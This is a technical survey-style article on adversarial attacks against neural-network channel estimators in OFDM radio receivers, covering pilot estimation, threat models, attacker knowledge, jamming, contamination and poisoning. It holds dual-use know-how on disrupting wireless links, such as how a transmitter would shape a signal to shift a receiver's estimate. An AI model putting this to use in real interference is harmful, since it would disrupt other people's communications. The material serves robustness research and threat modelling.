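# Adversarial attacks on neural channel estimators: threat models and perturbation budgets

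## Estimating a radio channel from pilot signals

A channel estimator is the part of a radio receiver that works out how the path from the transmitter has changed a signal. Phones, base stations and Wi-Fi routers all need one to decode their data. Engineers long built estimators from statistics and linear algebra, and over the past decade researchers have also trained neural networks for the job. A small disturbance designed for a particular network can cause much larger errors in its output than ordinary noise of the same strength. An adversarial attack on a neural channel estimator exploits this weakness over a radio link. The attacker disturbs the pilot signals that the receiver uses to estimate the channel, so the receiver decodes its data with a wrong estimate.

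The harm a disturbance can do depends on what the receiver measures, how it estimates the channel from those measurements, and the error metric.

### Fading, tones and pilots

A radio signal rarely reaches its receiver by a single path. Walls, floors and vehicles reflect it, and the copies arrive with different strengths and delays. Where they arrive in step they reinforce one another, and where they arrive out of step they cancel. The resulting swings in strength and phase are what engineers call fading. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Over-the-Air Evaluation of a Digital Twin-Driven … Neural Receiver*, write the channel at frequency f as a sum over the paths p:

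h(f) = Σ aₚ · e^(−j2πf·τₚ)

Here aₚ is the strength and phase of a path, as a complex number, and τₚ is its delay.

When a signal reaches a receiver along two equally strong paths, one 30 metres longer than the other, the two copies arrive 100 nanoseconds apart. If they cancel at one frequency, they reinforce each other 5 MHz higher, and the pattern repeats every 10 MHz. The pattern shifts as the difference in path length changes. At the 3.3 GHz carrier used in Chen and colleagues' tests, a change of about 4.5 centimetres in that difference turns reinforcement into cancellation, so a moving receiver has to measure the channel repeatedly.

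Orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing (OFDM), the transmission scheme of Wi-Fi, 4G and 5G, makes the problem manageable. It splits a wide band into many narrow tones and sends a separate symbol on each, in parallel. A 5G tone is often 30 kHz wide, which is tiny next to a fading pattern that repeats every 10 MHz, so the channel barely changes across it. On that tone the whole tangle of reflections shrinks to one complex number h, whose magnitude is the gain and whose angle is the phase shift. The received value is

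y = x·h + w

where x is the transmitted symbol and w is noise. With N tones there are N such equations, and h, y and w then also stand for the lists of N values.

The receiver needs h to recover x. Suppose the transmitter sends one of four symbols spaced evenly around a circle, and h = 0.6 + 0.8j. This channel leaves each symbol's amplitude unchanged but rotates it by about 53 degrees, past the boundary with the neighbouring symbol, which is 45 degrees away. A receiver that ignored the channel would read the wrong symbol every time, even without noise.

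The receiver cannot solve one equation for both the channel and the transmitted symbol. The transmitter therefore sends pilots, symbols the receiver knows in advance, at agreed positions. In 5G, the pilots sent with data are called demodulation reference signals (DMRS). *Attention-Aided MMSE for OFDM Channel Estimation* (Ha, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a typical 5G layout in which a block of 72 tones by 14 time slots has 1,008 positions, and pilots occupy 72 of them, about 7 percent. The estimator has to reduce the noise in the measurements at those positions and estimate the channel at the rest.

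*CARNet* (2026) describes how a 5G receiver uses pilots to recover data. The receiver estimates the channel at the pilots, interpolates over time and frequency, and uses the full estimate to undo the channel's effect on the data symbols. It then converts the result into soft bits, which are bit estimates with a degree of confidence, and passes them to an error-correcting decoder. An attacker who corrupts only the pilots can therefore also corrupt the recovered data symbols.

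### Least squares, and how to score an estimate

The simplest estimate divides the received pilot by the known one. This is the least-squares (LS) estimate, y/x.

For the same channel, h = 0.6 + 0.8j, and a pilot x = j, the received value without noise is x·h = −0.8 + 0.6j. Noise of w = 0.1 − 0.05j changes it to y = −0.7 + 0.55j. Dividing y by the pilot gives a channel estimate of 0.55 + 0.7j. The estimate's error is −0.05 − 0.1j, which equals w/x, so the division removes the pilot but not the noise.

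The LS estimate divides the received pilot y by the known pilot x, so an attacker who adds δ to y shifts the estimate by δ/x. Mendonça, Diniz and colleagues (2024) call this shift η in *Adversarial Training for Jamming-Robust Channel Estimation in OFDM Systems*. Pilots usually have magnitude one, in which case δ and η have the same magnitude.

Evaluating a channel estimate involves three quantities. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the average power of the received signal divided by the power of the noise. The mean squared error (MSE) is the squared error |ĥ − h|², summed over the tones and averaged over many channels and noise draws, where ĥ is the estimate of the channel h. The normalised MSE (NMSE) is the MSE divided by the average energy of the channel, which makes errors on strong and weak channels comparable.

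Engineers usually give SNR and NMSE in decibels, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. If a receiver always reported ĥ = 0, its error would equal the channel, so its NMSE would be 1, or 0 dB. An NMSE above 0 dB is therefore worse than always reporting zero. At −20 dB, the error has 1 percent of the channel's energy. For the tone in the worked example, the squared error is 0.0125 and the channel's energy is 1, so the NMSE for that single draw is about −19 dB.

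For LS with unit pilots, the error energy equals the noise energy, so the NMSE in dB is the negative of the SNR in dB. At an SNR of 10 dB, LS has an average NMSE of −10 dB.

Error figures from different papers may not be directly comparable because the papers average errors differently. Some researchers divide the average error by the average channel energy, some average the ratio of error to channel energy, and *Geometry-Informed Neural Network for Pilot-Limited Channel Estimation via Sensing from Uplink Traffic* (2026) trains its network on the average of that ratio's logarithm. A few very bad estimates raise an average of logarithms far less than an average of ratios, so an attack that ruins one transmission in fifty may look harmless or alarming depending on which average is used.

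### The LMMSE filter

LS estimates the channel at each tone separately, so it ignores the information in neighbouring tones. In the two-path example above, the phase between the two copies changes by only about one degree from one tone to the next, so neighbouring tones have almost the same channel, but their noise is independent. When two neighbouring LS values differ sharply, the cause is therefore more likely to be noise than a change in the channel.

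The linear minimum mean squared error (LMMSE) estimator turns this into arithmetic. It needs the channel's covariance matrix R, which records how strongly each tone's channel goes together with every other tone's, and the noise power σ². With unit pilots,

ĥ = R(R + σ²I)⁻¹ · (y/x)

where I is the identity matrix. Edfors, Sandell and colleagues (1996), in *OFDM Channel Estimation by Singular Value Decomposition*, built a cheap version of this filter for OFDM from the correlation between frequencies.

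Suppose two tones each have average power 1, the correlation between them is 0.9, and the noise power is 0.1, so the SNR is 10 dB. The LS estimates can be split into a common part and a difference part. The channel has power 1.9 in the common pattern and 0.1 in the difference pattern. The LMMSE filter multiplies each part by its channel power divided by the sum of that power and the noise power, which gives 1.9/2.0 = 0.95 for the common part and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for the difference. If the LS estimates are 1.2 and 0.8, the common part is 1.0 and the difference part is ±0.2, so LMMSE returns 1.05 and 0.85. The average NMSE improves from −10 dB with LS to −11.4 dB with LMMSE.

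With N tones, the filter does the same for N patterns, the eigenvectors of R. *SIM-Aided Near-Field Channel and Localization Estimation With Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) gives the general form, in which the filter multiplies each pattern by λ/(λ + σ²), where λ is the channel power in that pattern. This leaves patterns with a strong channel almost unchanged and shrinks those dominated by noise towards zero. Many closely related tones produce many noisy patterns to suppress, so the gain over LS can be much larger than in the toy case.

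If the channel and noise are both Gaussian, no estimator, linear or not, has a lower MSE than LMMSE. However, LMMSE depends on R, and Ha and colleagues point out that a receiver often cannot obtain accurate statistics and that using them requires a computationally intensive matrix inversion. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Flow*, raise the same problem for fast-changing environments, where the statistics drift. When the statistics are fixed, LMMSE is a fixed matrix, so its response to an attack is easy to calculate.

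### What the neural networks do

A neural channel estimator, f, maps the received pilots or the LS estimate to ĥ. Its designers usually train it to a small MSE on simulated channels, for which they know the true h. Jiang and colleagues note that such training drives the network towards the average of all channels consistent with what the receiver observed. For Gaussian channels, that average is the LMMSE estimate. *Achieving Robust Channel Estimation Neural Networks by Designed Training Data* (2025) therefore assumes that a well-trained network behaves much like an MMSE filter, though it acknowledges that the match is not exact. The network can be pictured as an LMMSE-like filter that got its statistics from the training data and whose shrinkage, unlike that of LMMSE, can change with the input.

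The simplest design refines an LS estimate. Mendonça and colleagues use a small network with one hidden layer that takes the LS values and returns corrected ones. The network is worth using when the textbook model doesn't hold, for instance when the transmitter clips its signal peaks or leaves too short a guard interval between symbols.

ChannelNet, which Ha and colleagues count among the earliest such frameworks, treats the time-frequency grid as an image. It interpolates between the sparse pilots to get a blurry, noisy image of the channel, then uses a convolutional network designed for sharpening low-resolution photographs to add detail and a second one to remove noise. Channelformer, a later design with about 110,000 parameters, treats the LS values at the pilots as a sequence. It uses attention (the mechanism behind language models) to relate distant pilots to one another, then rebuilds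 the full grid with convolutions.

A neural receiver skips the explicit channel estimate. *Superimposed DMRS for Spectrally Efficient 6G Uplink Multi-User OFDM* (2025) describes DeepRx as using convolutional layers to infer the transmitted symbols directly from the received grid. A more recent example, Chen and colleagues' receiver, takes six numbers for each grid position: the real and imaginary parts of the received value, the real and imaginary parts of a rough LS channel estimate, and the distances to the nearest pilot in time and in frequency. Eight rounds of convolution turn these into four soft bits per position, which go to the standard 5G decoder. A second output estimates the channel, but it serves only as an extra training signal.

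The refining network and the image network both output a channel estimate ĥ, so an attacker can aim to raise its MSE. A neural receiver may not produce an ĥ, in which case the attacker has to aim to cause bit errors instead.

### Where neural estimators stand

Neural networks improve channel estimation, but not uniformly. Ha and colleagues trained an attention network to produce the coefficients of a linear filter, which in simulation had about 43 percent (2.4 dB) lower NMSE than conventional MMSE. Such a gain is possible because LMMSE is optimal only for Gaussian channels with the right statistics. Ha and colleagues credit the gain to the network's ability to capture statistics that change over time. They also report 48 percent lower NMSE than Channelformer, a purely neural design. If both percentages come from the same conditions, Channelformer did slightly worse than the classical filter.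 Jiang and colleagues instead use a generative model of channels, and gain 2.7 dB at low SNR over an earlier generative method.

According to Ericsson's *AI-powered receivers boost spectral efficiency in adverse radio conditions*, good classical algorithms are already close to ideal in most typical operating conditions. In Ericsson's simulations, a neural receiver raised throughput by about 30 percent at low SNR, where channel estimates are poor. At high SNR, its throughput was about five percent higher than that of a receiver with perfect channel knowledge, because it needed fewer pilots, leaving more room for data.

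Chen and colleagues tested their neural receiver over the air in a corridor that they had scanned and simulated to produce its training data. At one position around a corner, it reached 16.2 Mb/s, against 4.1 Mb/s for a conventional receiver. The same kind of network trained on generic data reached only 2.4 Mb/s there. At the weakest position, the generically trained network's throughput fell to zero, while the conventional receiver reached 3.4 Mb/s. The test covered only the corridor simulated in training, but it clearly suggests that a network's performance can depend heavily on its training data. *Site-Specific Finetuning of Neural Receivers with Real-World 5G NR Measurements* (2026) addresses the same problem by retraining on recorded 5G signals.

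Standards bodies have so far left receiver design mostly to manufacturers. 3GPP, the partnership that writes the 4G, 5G and 6G specifications, began studying AI for the 5G air interface in Release 18. *A Tale of Two Mobile Generations* (2025) reports that Release 19 then specified its use for beam management, positioning and the prediction of channel reports. Channel estimation from pilots is not on that list. Lin (2026) explains in *Toward AI-Native 6G Air Interface* that a neural network that works with the existing pilots is an implementation detail and requires no change to the transmitter. A manufacturer can therefore ship one without a change to the standard.

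Once the network is good enough to justify sending fewer pilots, the transmitter and receiver must agree on the change. *Industrial Viewpoints on RAN Technologies for 6G* (2025) describes sending fewer pilots as a promising use of neural receivers. A working draft from November 2025, 3GPP's *Updates on observation for 6GR AI/ML use cases identification/categorization* (2025), counts 25 contributors with preliminary results on sparser pilots, 12 on pilots superimposed on the data and 9 on sending no pilots. Most of the 25 had a network that outputs a channel estimate, about half had one that outputs soft bits, and some had both. Sparser pilots would probably also help an attacker, who could concentrate a fixed amount of energy on fewer pilot symbols, each of which has more effect on the estimate.

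Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *6G as It Is Actually Being Built*, report that 3GPP is keeping OFDM, so the tone-by-tone model will still apply in 6G. They report that 3GPP's study of the radio interface is due in June 2027 and that the protocols of the first 6G release should freeze in December 2028. They also report that 3GPP will not standardise the AI models, so an attacker will not be able to look up a phone's estimator in a specification.

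### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a trained network's output badly wrong. For a channel estimator, the input is the received pilots or the LS estimate, and the wrong output is an estimate ĥ far from the true channel h.

Random noise also makes ĥ worse, but it isn't designed for the network. It falls on every tone independently, its effects partly cancel, and a good estimator has learned to suppress much of it. An attacker can choose the value on each tone so that the effects add up, and can put the energy into patterns that the estimator lets through. Mendonça and colleagues distinguish two kinds of jamming on this basis. A conventional jammer transmits Gaussian noise, needs no knowledge of the receiver, and degrades LS and neural estimators alike. Their NN-based jammers compute the signal from the gradient of the network's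 own error. Both kinds raise the MSE partly through power alone, so an attack's design has added something only if the attack does more damage than random noise of equal energy.

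## What the attacker can reach and what the attacker knows

An attacker who computes a jamming signal from the gradient of a network's error needs the network's weights, a good idea of its input, and a way to get the signal into the receiver. Some studies assume the attacker has all of this and even knows the noise inside the receiver's electronics. Others assume only a radio and a rough idea of the surroundings. The same rise in MSE can therefore mean very different things in different studies.

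A threat model sets out what a study grants. For an attack on a channel estimator it takes four statements:

- the goal, which is either an estimate as wrong as possible or an estimate close to a false channel of the attacker's choosing
- the point of entry, where the disturbance joins the signal
- the knowledge the attacker has when designing the disturbance
- the limit on the disturbance's size, in a stated norm

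A complete threat model might describe an attacker that tries to raise the MSE of the channel estimate by transmitting from one antenna during the pilot symbols. The attacker knows the estimator's weights and the pilot sequence but not the current channel, and uses at most a tenth of the legitimate transmitter's power. If a study omits the attacker's goal, access, knowledge or power limit, readers can't compare its result with another study's.

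The US standards institute NIST (2025) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and most of its terms also apply to channel estimators. In NIST's terms, disturbing the pilots of a trained estimator is an evasion attack, because the attacker changes the model's input but not the model. NIST calls this capability testing data control. It describes evasion mostly through classifiers, where an attack succeeds when the label changes. A channel estimator outputs complex numbers that always contain some error, so success has to be defined as a stated amount of error.

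### Three points of entry

The attacker has the deepest access in what Mendonça and colleagues call inner-receiver invasion, where it has compromised the receiver's processing chain and adds η to the LS estimate just before the estimate enters the network.

An attacker can also perturb the signal at the receive antennas. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026) simulated attacks on neural receivers by adding a perturbation δ to the received value at each antenna, before any processing.

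Finally, the attacker can use its own transmitter. *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models one with 32 antennas. The attack targets a phone that estimates its channel with an LMMSE filter, compresses the estimate with a neural network and sends the result back to the base station.

A transmitted signal s reaches the receiver through the attacker's own channel g, which plays the same part on the path from attacker to receiver as h does on the legitimate path. On each pilot tone the receiver then gets

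y = x·h + g·s + w

so the disturbance at the antenna is δ = g·s. When the receiver divides by the pilot, this becomes

η = δ/x = g·s/x

To shift the LS estimate by a chosen η, the attacker has to transmit s = x·η/g. Suppose the pilot is x = j and the attacker wants η = 0.1. The perturbation at the antenna must then be δ = x·η = 0.1j. If g = 0.3 − 0.4j, this requires s = −0.16 + 0.12j, which has an amplitude of 0.2. That is twice the amplitude of δ, so s has four times the power.

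*Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (2019), a study of networks that recognise a signal's modulation, separates attacks made with direct access to the classifier's input from attacks sent over the air. NIST makes a similar distinction between feature space, the numbers a model reads, and problem space, the objects an attacker can actually make. It notes that attacks that ignore the constraints between the two often produce inputs that cannot exist.

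A study that sets η or δ directly leaves out the power an attacker would need to divide by g, which can be large. On a tone where g has faded to an amplitude of 0.05, the attacker must transmit 400 times the power of the δ it wants to deliver. If g follows Rayleigh fading, the usual model for a path with many reflections and no direct line, the average of 1/|g|² is infinite, so no finite average power can deliver a chosen disturbance exactly on every tone. A real attacker would have to give up on the weakest tones. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) found in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* that attacks designed without regard to the channel fail.

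Multiple receive antennas further limit the perturbations a real attacker can produce. Saini and colleagues' receiver has 2 antennas and handles blocks of 14 time slots by 128 tones, so δ has 3,584 complex entries, and the simulated attacker sets each one freely. A real attacker with one antenna chooses only one value per tone and time slot, or 1,792 values, and g determines how each value divides between the two receive antennas. An attacker with two or more antennas could in principle set all 3,584 entries independently if it knew g for each of its antennas.

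An OFDM receiver has to collect a whole symbol before it can separate the tones, and with tones 30 kHz apart a symbol lasts about 33 microseconds. An attacker who waited to hear the pilot on each tone before designing s would therefore finish only after the pilot had ended. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2022) also argue, in *Undermining Deep Learning Based Channel Estimation via Adversarial Wireless Signal Fabrication*, that intercepting a signal, predicting the network's output and adding a tailored disturbance is almost impossible in real time, so they design disturbances that don't depend on the current signal.

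Mendonça and colleagues also have a transmitted version of their attack, called eavesdropping-assisted jamming. Two listening devices estimate a channel by sending each other a known message, then pass the estimate to a jammer near the legitimate transmitter. The jammer sends s = x·η/h, which is the map above with the legitimate channel h in place of g. This is correct only if the jammer's path to the receiver matches the transmitter's. At the 2 GHz carrier in their simulations, a path difference of only 7.5 centimetres reverses the signal's phase, so the jammer has to be very near the transmitter. They accept that the match is harder to achieve at GHz frequencies and leave the effect of a partial match to future work. They also simplify the signal to a scaled copy of η, without the factor x/h on each tone. Under their own model, that copy reaches the network as η multiplied by h/x, which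 is a different pattern from the one computed from the gradient.

The formula with h is exact when the attacker is the legitimate transmitter. If a transmitter sends x + Δ where the receiver expects x, the LS estimate becomes h·(1 + Δ/x), which does not depend on g, and the perturbation's timing and phase are automatically correct. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation*, altered the pilots of Wi-Fi packets in this way to fool networks that recognise people and their activities from channel measurements. In tests with 35 participants over three months, the attack succeeded 90 percent of the time against activity recognition and 84 percent against user authentication. This kind of attack applies where whoever controls the transmitter has a reason to deceive the receiver, which is not the case for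 an ordinary phone or base station.

### Six kinds of knowledge

NIST grades the attacker's knowledge as white-box (full knowledge of the machine learning system), black-box (little or none) or grey-box (anything between, such as the architecture without the weights). These grades cover knowledge of the network but not of the radio link, so two white-box attackers can differ in what they know about the channel and the noise. In Saini and colleagues' main test, the white-box attacker also knows the current channel and computes its gradient on the same noise sample and transmitted codeword that the receiver gets. Zhai and colleagues' white-box attacker knows neither the current legitimate channel nor the noise, and uses one waveform generator for every transmission.

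A white-box attacker knows the network's weights. Hou and colleagues justify assuming such an attacker by arguing that channel estimation algorithms are usually public. This is true of textbook algorithms and of networks in published papers, but not of the unstandardised networks inside phones. NIST's black-box attacker sends queries to a model and reads the answers, but an attacker can't easily do this to a phone's network because a channel estimate normally stays inside the chip that computed it.

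The remaining option is for the attacker to train a surrogate network and design the attack on it instead of on the real one. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Learning Based Power Control in Wireless Communications*, consider an attacker who does this against a base station's network for allocating transmit power. A surrogate's effectiveness depends on its training data, which for radio varies with location. *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) reports that training the surrogate on inputs from a different channel distribution than the target's severely limits the attack.

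The pilot sequence and its schedule are much easier to get, because they follow published rules or repeat. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers*, rely on a fixed pattern so that their attacker can collect pilots and train a surrogate on them. An attacker that doesn't know the schedule has to spread its energy over data as well as pilots. If it lacks only the sequence, it can still disturb the estimate but can't choose the direction of η = g·s/x.

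The current legitimate channel h is harder for an attacker to learn, because it describes the path between two other people's antennas. An attacker can sometimes overhear an estimate of it. Tung, Han and colleagues point out in *Vulnerability and Protection of Channel State Information in Multiuser MIMO Networks* that Wi-Fi clients send their channel estimates to the access point in plaintext. Such an estimate describes the channel at an earlier moment, so it helps only while nothing moves. Simulated attacks often assume the attacker knows more than this. Mendonça and colleagues compute their gradient from the network's error against the training label, a noisy copy of the true channel. In a live system even the receiver doesn't have that label, because the estimator's job is to find the channel.

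The current noise w arises largely in the receiver's own amplifier, so no outside antenna can measure it. Only an attacker who already has access to the inside of the receiver can carry out an attack that needs w.

An attacker may know its channel g exactly or only statistically. Hou and colleagues' attacker gets a nearly exact value from the receiver's acknowledgements by assuming that the channel is the same in both directions, then divides its signal by that value. The assumption suits systems in which both directions share a frequency, as in Wi-Fi. In Zhai and colleagues' system the two directions use different bands, so listening to the phone would not directly give g in the band where the attacker transmits. Their main attacker knows only the distribution of g. They compare it with one that knows the exact value, which helps most where there is no direct path between attacker and phone.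 The statistical attacker still knows the average gain, how power spreads over the delays, and the direction and phase of the direct path. At their 2 GHz carrier, moving the attacker 7.5 centimetres towards the phone shifts that phase by half a turn.

Timing and phase determine whether s arrives as designed. A half-turn phase error replaces η with −η, so an attack meant to push the estimate towards a false channel pushes it away. Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, consider phase alignment too hard to obtain without the cooperation of the communicating devices, and give their attacker a random phase shift. Hou and colleagues also give their attacker a random phase shift, and require only symbol-level timing, which they say a radio with a resolution of 0.1 microseconds can achieve in a 10 MHz system. A timing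 offset of 0.1 microseconds rotates the disturbance a little more on each successive tone, adding up to a full turn across a 10 MHz band, so an attack that depends on the exact phase relation between distant tones would fail.

*Intelligent Disruption* (2026), which concerns systems whose transmitter and receiver are both neural networks, grants attackers some of the most access and knowledge. It assumes that they are synchronised and "information-rich", explicitly for worst-case analysis. The table shows how much the studies of pilots, receivers and channel information differ in what they assume an attacker can reach and know.

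| Threat model | Enters as | Weights | Pilots | Current h | Current noise | Attacker's channel g | Timing and phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendonça and colleagues, inner-receiver | η | yes | not needed | yes | yes, inside the LS estimate | not needed | not needed |
| Mendonça and colleagues, eavesdropping | s | yes | yes | a correlated estimate | no | assumes g = h | outside the study's scope |
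| Saini and colleagues, main test | δ | yes | yes, and the data | yes | yes | not in the model | exact |
| Zhai and colleagues | s | yes | yes | no | no | statistics; exact in a comparison | exact |
| Hou and colleagues | s | yes | not needed | no | no | an estimate | symbol-level timing, random phase |
| Bahramali and colleagues | δ with a random phase | yes, or a surrogate | not needed | no | no | only its random phase | random phase |
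| Kim and colleagues, power control | changed channel gains | surrogate | not in the model | gains, with up to 20% error | no | not in the model | not in the model |

No row combines unknown weights with a transmitted signal s that passes through a fully modelled g. Bahramali and colleagues' black-box attack comes closest.

### Jamming, contamination, poisoning and false reports

Older jamming attacks also damage channel estimates. Barrage jamming spreads conventional noise over the whole band, while pilot jamming concentrates the same noise energy on the pilots. If pilots occupy a fourteenth of the positions in a 5G layout, pilot jamming puts 14 times as much energy on each one, a gain of more than 11 dB. A fair noise baseline for an adversarial attack therefore has to target only the pilots too. Comparing the attack with barrage jamming would mix the benefit of its adversarial design with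 the benefit of knowing the pilot schedule.

To contaminate the pilots, an attacker needs to know the pilot sequence but not the neural network. The attacker transmits the pilot itself, s = α·x, and the LS estimate becomes h + α·g. With h = 0.6 + 0.8j, g = 0.3 − 0.4j and α = 1, the estimate without noise is 0.9 + 0.4j, which is correct for the combined channel. The sum of two channels looks like a channel, so a filter that suppresses unlikely patterns lets most of it through. Zhai and colleagues observe that separating arbitrary legitimate and contaminating channels takes additional information. Contamination can also make a base station steer its transmission according to a mixture of the victim's channel and the attacker's. An adversarial η, by contrast, exploits one particular f and may have much less effect on the LS estimate.

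A poisoning attack changes the network, so its effect lasts until someone retrains the network, while an evasion attack on a fixed estimator ends with the transmission. The distinction is less clear for receivers that retrain on incoming pilots. Wu and colleagues attack such a receiver by collecting pilots, training a surrogate, computing a disturbance on the surrogate and adding it to later pilots, which the receiver then uses as training data. The signal in the air has the form y + δ, as in an evasion attack, but the harm appears in the data symbols that the receiver decodes with its updated weights. A manufacturer that retrains receivers in the field to suit them to a site has to consider both threats from the same antenna.

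In many systems, a device measures its channel and reports the result to the base station. A dishonest device can send a falsified report without disturbing any radio signal. Error checks don't catch this because they only detect bits corrupted in transmission.

Kim and colleagues' power-control study covers two kinds of attacker in one model. A base station serves three users over 4, 10 or 20 tones. It sends pilots, each user reports the gains |h|² it measured, and a network uses those gains to divide power in a way that aims to maximise the rate of the worst-served user. The attacker is either an external transmitter that interferes with the pilots or a rogue user that reports fabricated gains. Both change the network's input, by a total of at most a set percentage of the original gains.

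With 4 tones and no attack, the network's rate for the worst-served user was 94.45 percent of the rate a conventional optimiser found. An attacker who changed one user's gains by up to 10 percent reduced this to 87.77 percent. Kim and colleagues then tested the attack with errors of up to 20 percent. The figure rose only to 87.84 percent when the errors were in the attacker's knowledge of the gains, and only to 88.67 percent when they were in the change the attacker caused. They conclude that the attack is robust to both errors.

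For the rogue user this conclusion looks sound, because such a user puts a number in its report and needs no timing, phase or channel of its own to deliver it. But it controls only its own report, and with 4 tones, attacking all three users did more damage than attacking the best single one. With 10 tones, the two did about equal damage for the attack that used the network's gradient.

The external transmitter has a harder task than the one modeled. Its interference adds η to the complex estimate h, so the reported gain becomes |h + η|². To lower a gain from 1 to 0.9, the attacker has to shift h by about 0.051 in exactly the opposite direction. If the phase is off by half a turn, the same interference raises the gain to about 1.105, and if it is off by a quarter turn, the gain stays almost unchanged at 1.003. An unknown phase reverses the sign of the change about half the time, whereas a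 20 percent error in the size of the change never does. Kim and colleagues' robustness test therefore supports the rogue user's attack much better than the transmitter's.

### An attacker already inside the receiver

Inner-receiver invasion assumes an attacker who can write into the receiver's software. Such an attacker could replace the whole channel estimate with zeros, swap the network for another or switch the radio off, so limiting the attack to a small η within a budget seems pointless. Mendonça and colleagues concede that such an intrusion may seem improbable in conventional settings, but they cite work on open radio access networks as describing attacks of this class. NIST leaves attacks on the platform that runs a model to traditional cybersecurity, which would not measure them in norms.

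The reply is that the intruder is a measuring device, and nobody has to believe in one. Every signal sent over the air reaches the network as some η. The disturbances that a real transmitter can deliver with a received size of at most ε are therefore a subset of all disturbances of that size, and the maximum over a set is never smaller than the maximum over its subset:

max of error(η) over all η with ‖η‖ ≤ ε ≥ max of error(g·s/x) over all s with ‖g·s/x‖ ≤ ε

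If no perturbation η of size ε can do serious harm, then no outside attacker can do serious harm at that received strength, whatever antennas it has and whatever it knows. NIST justifies white-box analysis in general the same way, as a test of a system against the worst case. The reply also answers the question about the budget, which now describes the signal strength an outside attacker could plausibly deliver rather than the intruder's restraint.

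The bound is weaker in practice because it holds for the true maximum, and an attack algorithm may not find the most damaging η. Saini and colleagues' standard gradient attacks barely beat random noise until they changed the function that the attack maximised. A weak simulated attack therefore does not rule out a stronger one. A strong attack shows that a weakness exists, but not that anyone can exploit it by radio, as Saini and colleagues say of their own results. The bound also requires ε to refer to the same place on both sides, so a limit on η cannot be translated into a limit on the transmitter without knowing how much power gets through g.

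The objection is correct that a small budget poorly describes an intruder with full control, but it is still useful for stress-testing the estimator.

An attacker can also have partial access, in which case the perturbation budget again corresponds to a real limit. In many 5G networks, the radio unit is separate from the base station's processing and connects to it over the fronthaul, a link that uses Ethernet-based protocols. Xing, Yoo and colleagues report in *On the Criticality of Integrity Protection in 5G Fronthaul Networks* that the 5G fronthaul standards do not make integrity protection mandatory. Someone who could alter that traffic might add δ to the received samples digitally, without inverting a channel g or using radio power. Such an attacker doesn't necessarily control the base station's software, and large changes might alert the operator. A study of this case would therefore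 have to base ε on what the operator's monitoring can detect, whereas a study of a radio attacker bases it on transmit power.

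## Non-targeted and targeted attacks on a channel estimate

An attacker who can perturb the pilots still needs a precise goal to compute the perturbation. Research on adversarial examples defines two such goals, both for classifiers. *SoK* (2024), a framework for comparing what attackers know, defines an adversarial example as targeted if the model outputs a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance, and as untargeted, or non-targeted, if any wrong label will do.

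When there are only a few possible labels, an attacker can build a non-targeted attack from targeted ones. In their study of networks that recognise a signal's modulation, Kim and colleagues describe an attacker who computes a perturbation towards each wrong modulation and picks the one that needs the least power. An attacker cannot try every wrong channel estimate this way, because there are infinitely many. *Adversarial Interaction Attack* (2021) gives this as the reason why most attacks on regression models, which output numbers instead of labels, have been non-targeted.

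### Success without a boundary

If a non-targeted attack succeeded whenever it produced "any wrong output", every transmission would count as a successful attack, because a channel estimate is always slightly wrong. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) point out in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* that a classifier's scores can change a lot without changing its label. Regression has no such margin, so every change in the output counts.

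The fast gradient method, which moves the input one step along the gradient of the loss, does not need classes, because the squared error of an estimate also has a gradient. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2020) argued in *Adversarial Attack on DL-based Massive MIMO CSI Feedback* that the method would not work on a network that compresses channel estimates for feedback, because a reconstruction has no classes. Other researchers have since used the gradient of the squared error to attack channel estimators. Without classes, the attacker only loses the natural stopping point that a label change provides.

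The non-targeted attack on a channel estimator f therefore becomes a maximisation:

maximise ‖f(y + δ) − h‖² subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Success is then a matter of degree, and a study can report it as the NMSE with and without the attack. A success rate also requires a stated tolerance. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) counts an attack on an image-processing regression network as successful if the output moves by at least a stated amount θ. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019) instead looks for the smallest perturbation that raises the output by at least t.

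An attack's success rate depends largely on the error threshold that defines success. If an attack raises every estimate's NMSE from −20 dB to −10 dB, its success rate is 100 percent at a threshold of −15 dB and zero at a threshold of −5 dB. A sensible threshold would be based on the receiver's needs, such as the error at which its decoder starts to fail.

### Error and displacement

The maximisation above contains the true channel h, which an attacker rarely knows. Balda and colleagues meet the same problem in image colouring, where the true colours of a grey photograph are generally unknown. They assume that the network's clean output is close to the truth, and maximise the change in the output instead:

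maximise ‖f(y + δ) − f(y)‖² subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This second quantity is the displacement. Write e = f(y) − h for the error before the attack and d = f(y + δ) − f(y) for the change the attack causes. The error under attack is e + d, and its energy is

‖e + d‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖d‖² + 2·Re⟨e, d⟩

The last term is positive when the attack pushes the estimate further in the direction of its existing error, and negative when it pushes the estimate back towards the true channel. If the clean NMSE is −20 dB and the displacement has the same energy as the clean error, the attack can raise the NMSE to as much as −14 dB or cancel the error entirely, depending on the displacement's direction. If the displacement is as large as the channel itself, the NMSE lies between −0.9 and 0.8 dB, so the direction hardly matters.

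Whether an attacker can exploit the last term depends on what the attacker knows. An ideal MMSE estimator outputs the average of all channels consistent with the received pilots, so its error averages to zero given those pilots. An attacker who sees the received pilots but not h has no more information about the error than the receiver has, so the last term also averages to zero for any δ the attacker chooses. The expected error is then the clean error plus the displacement, and both goals lead to the same perturbation.

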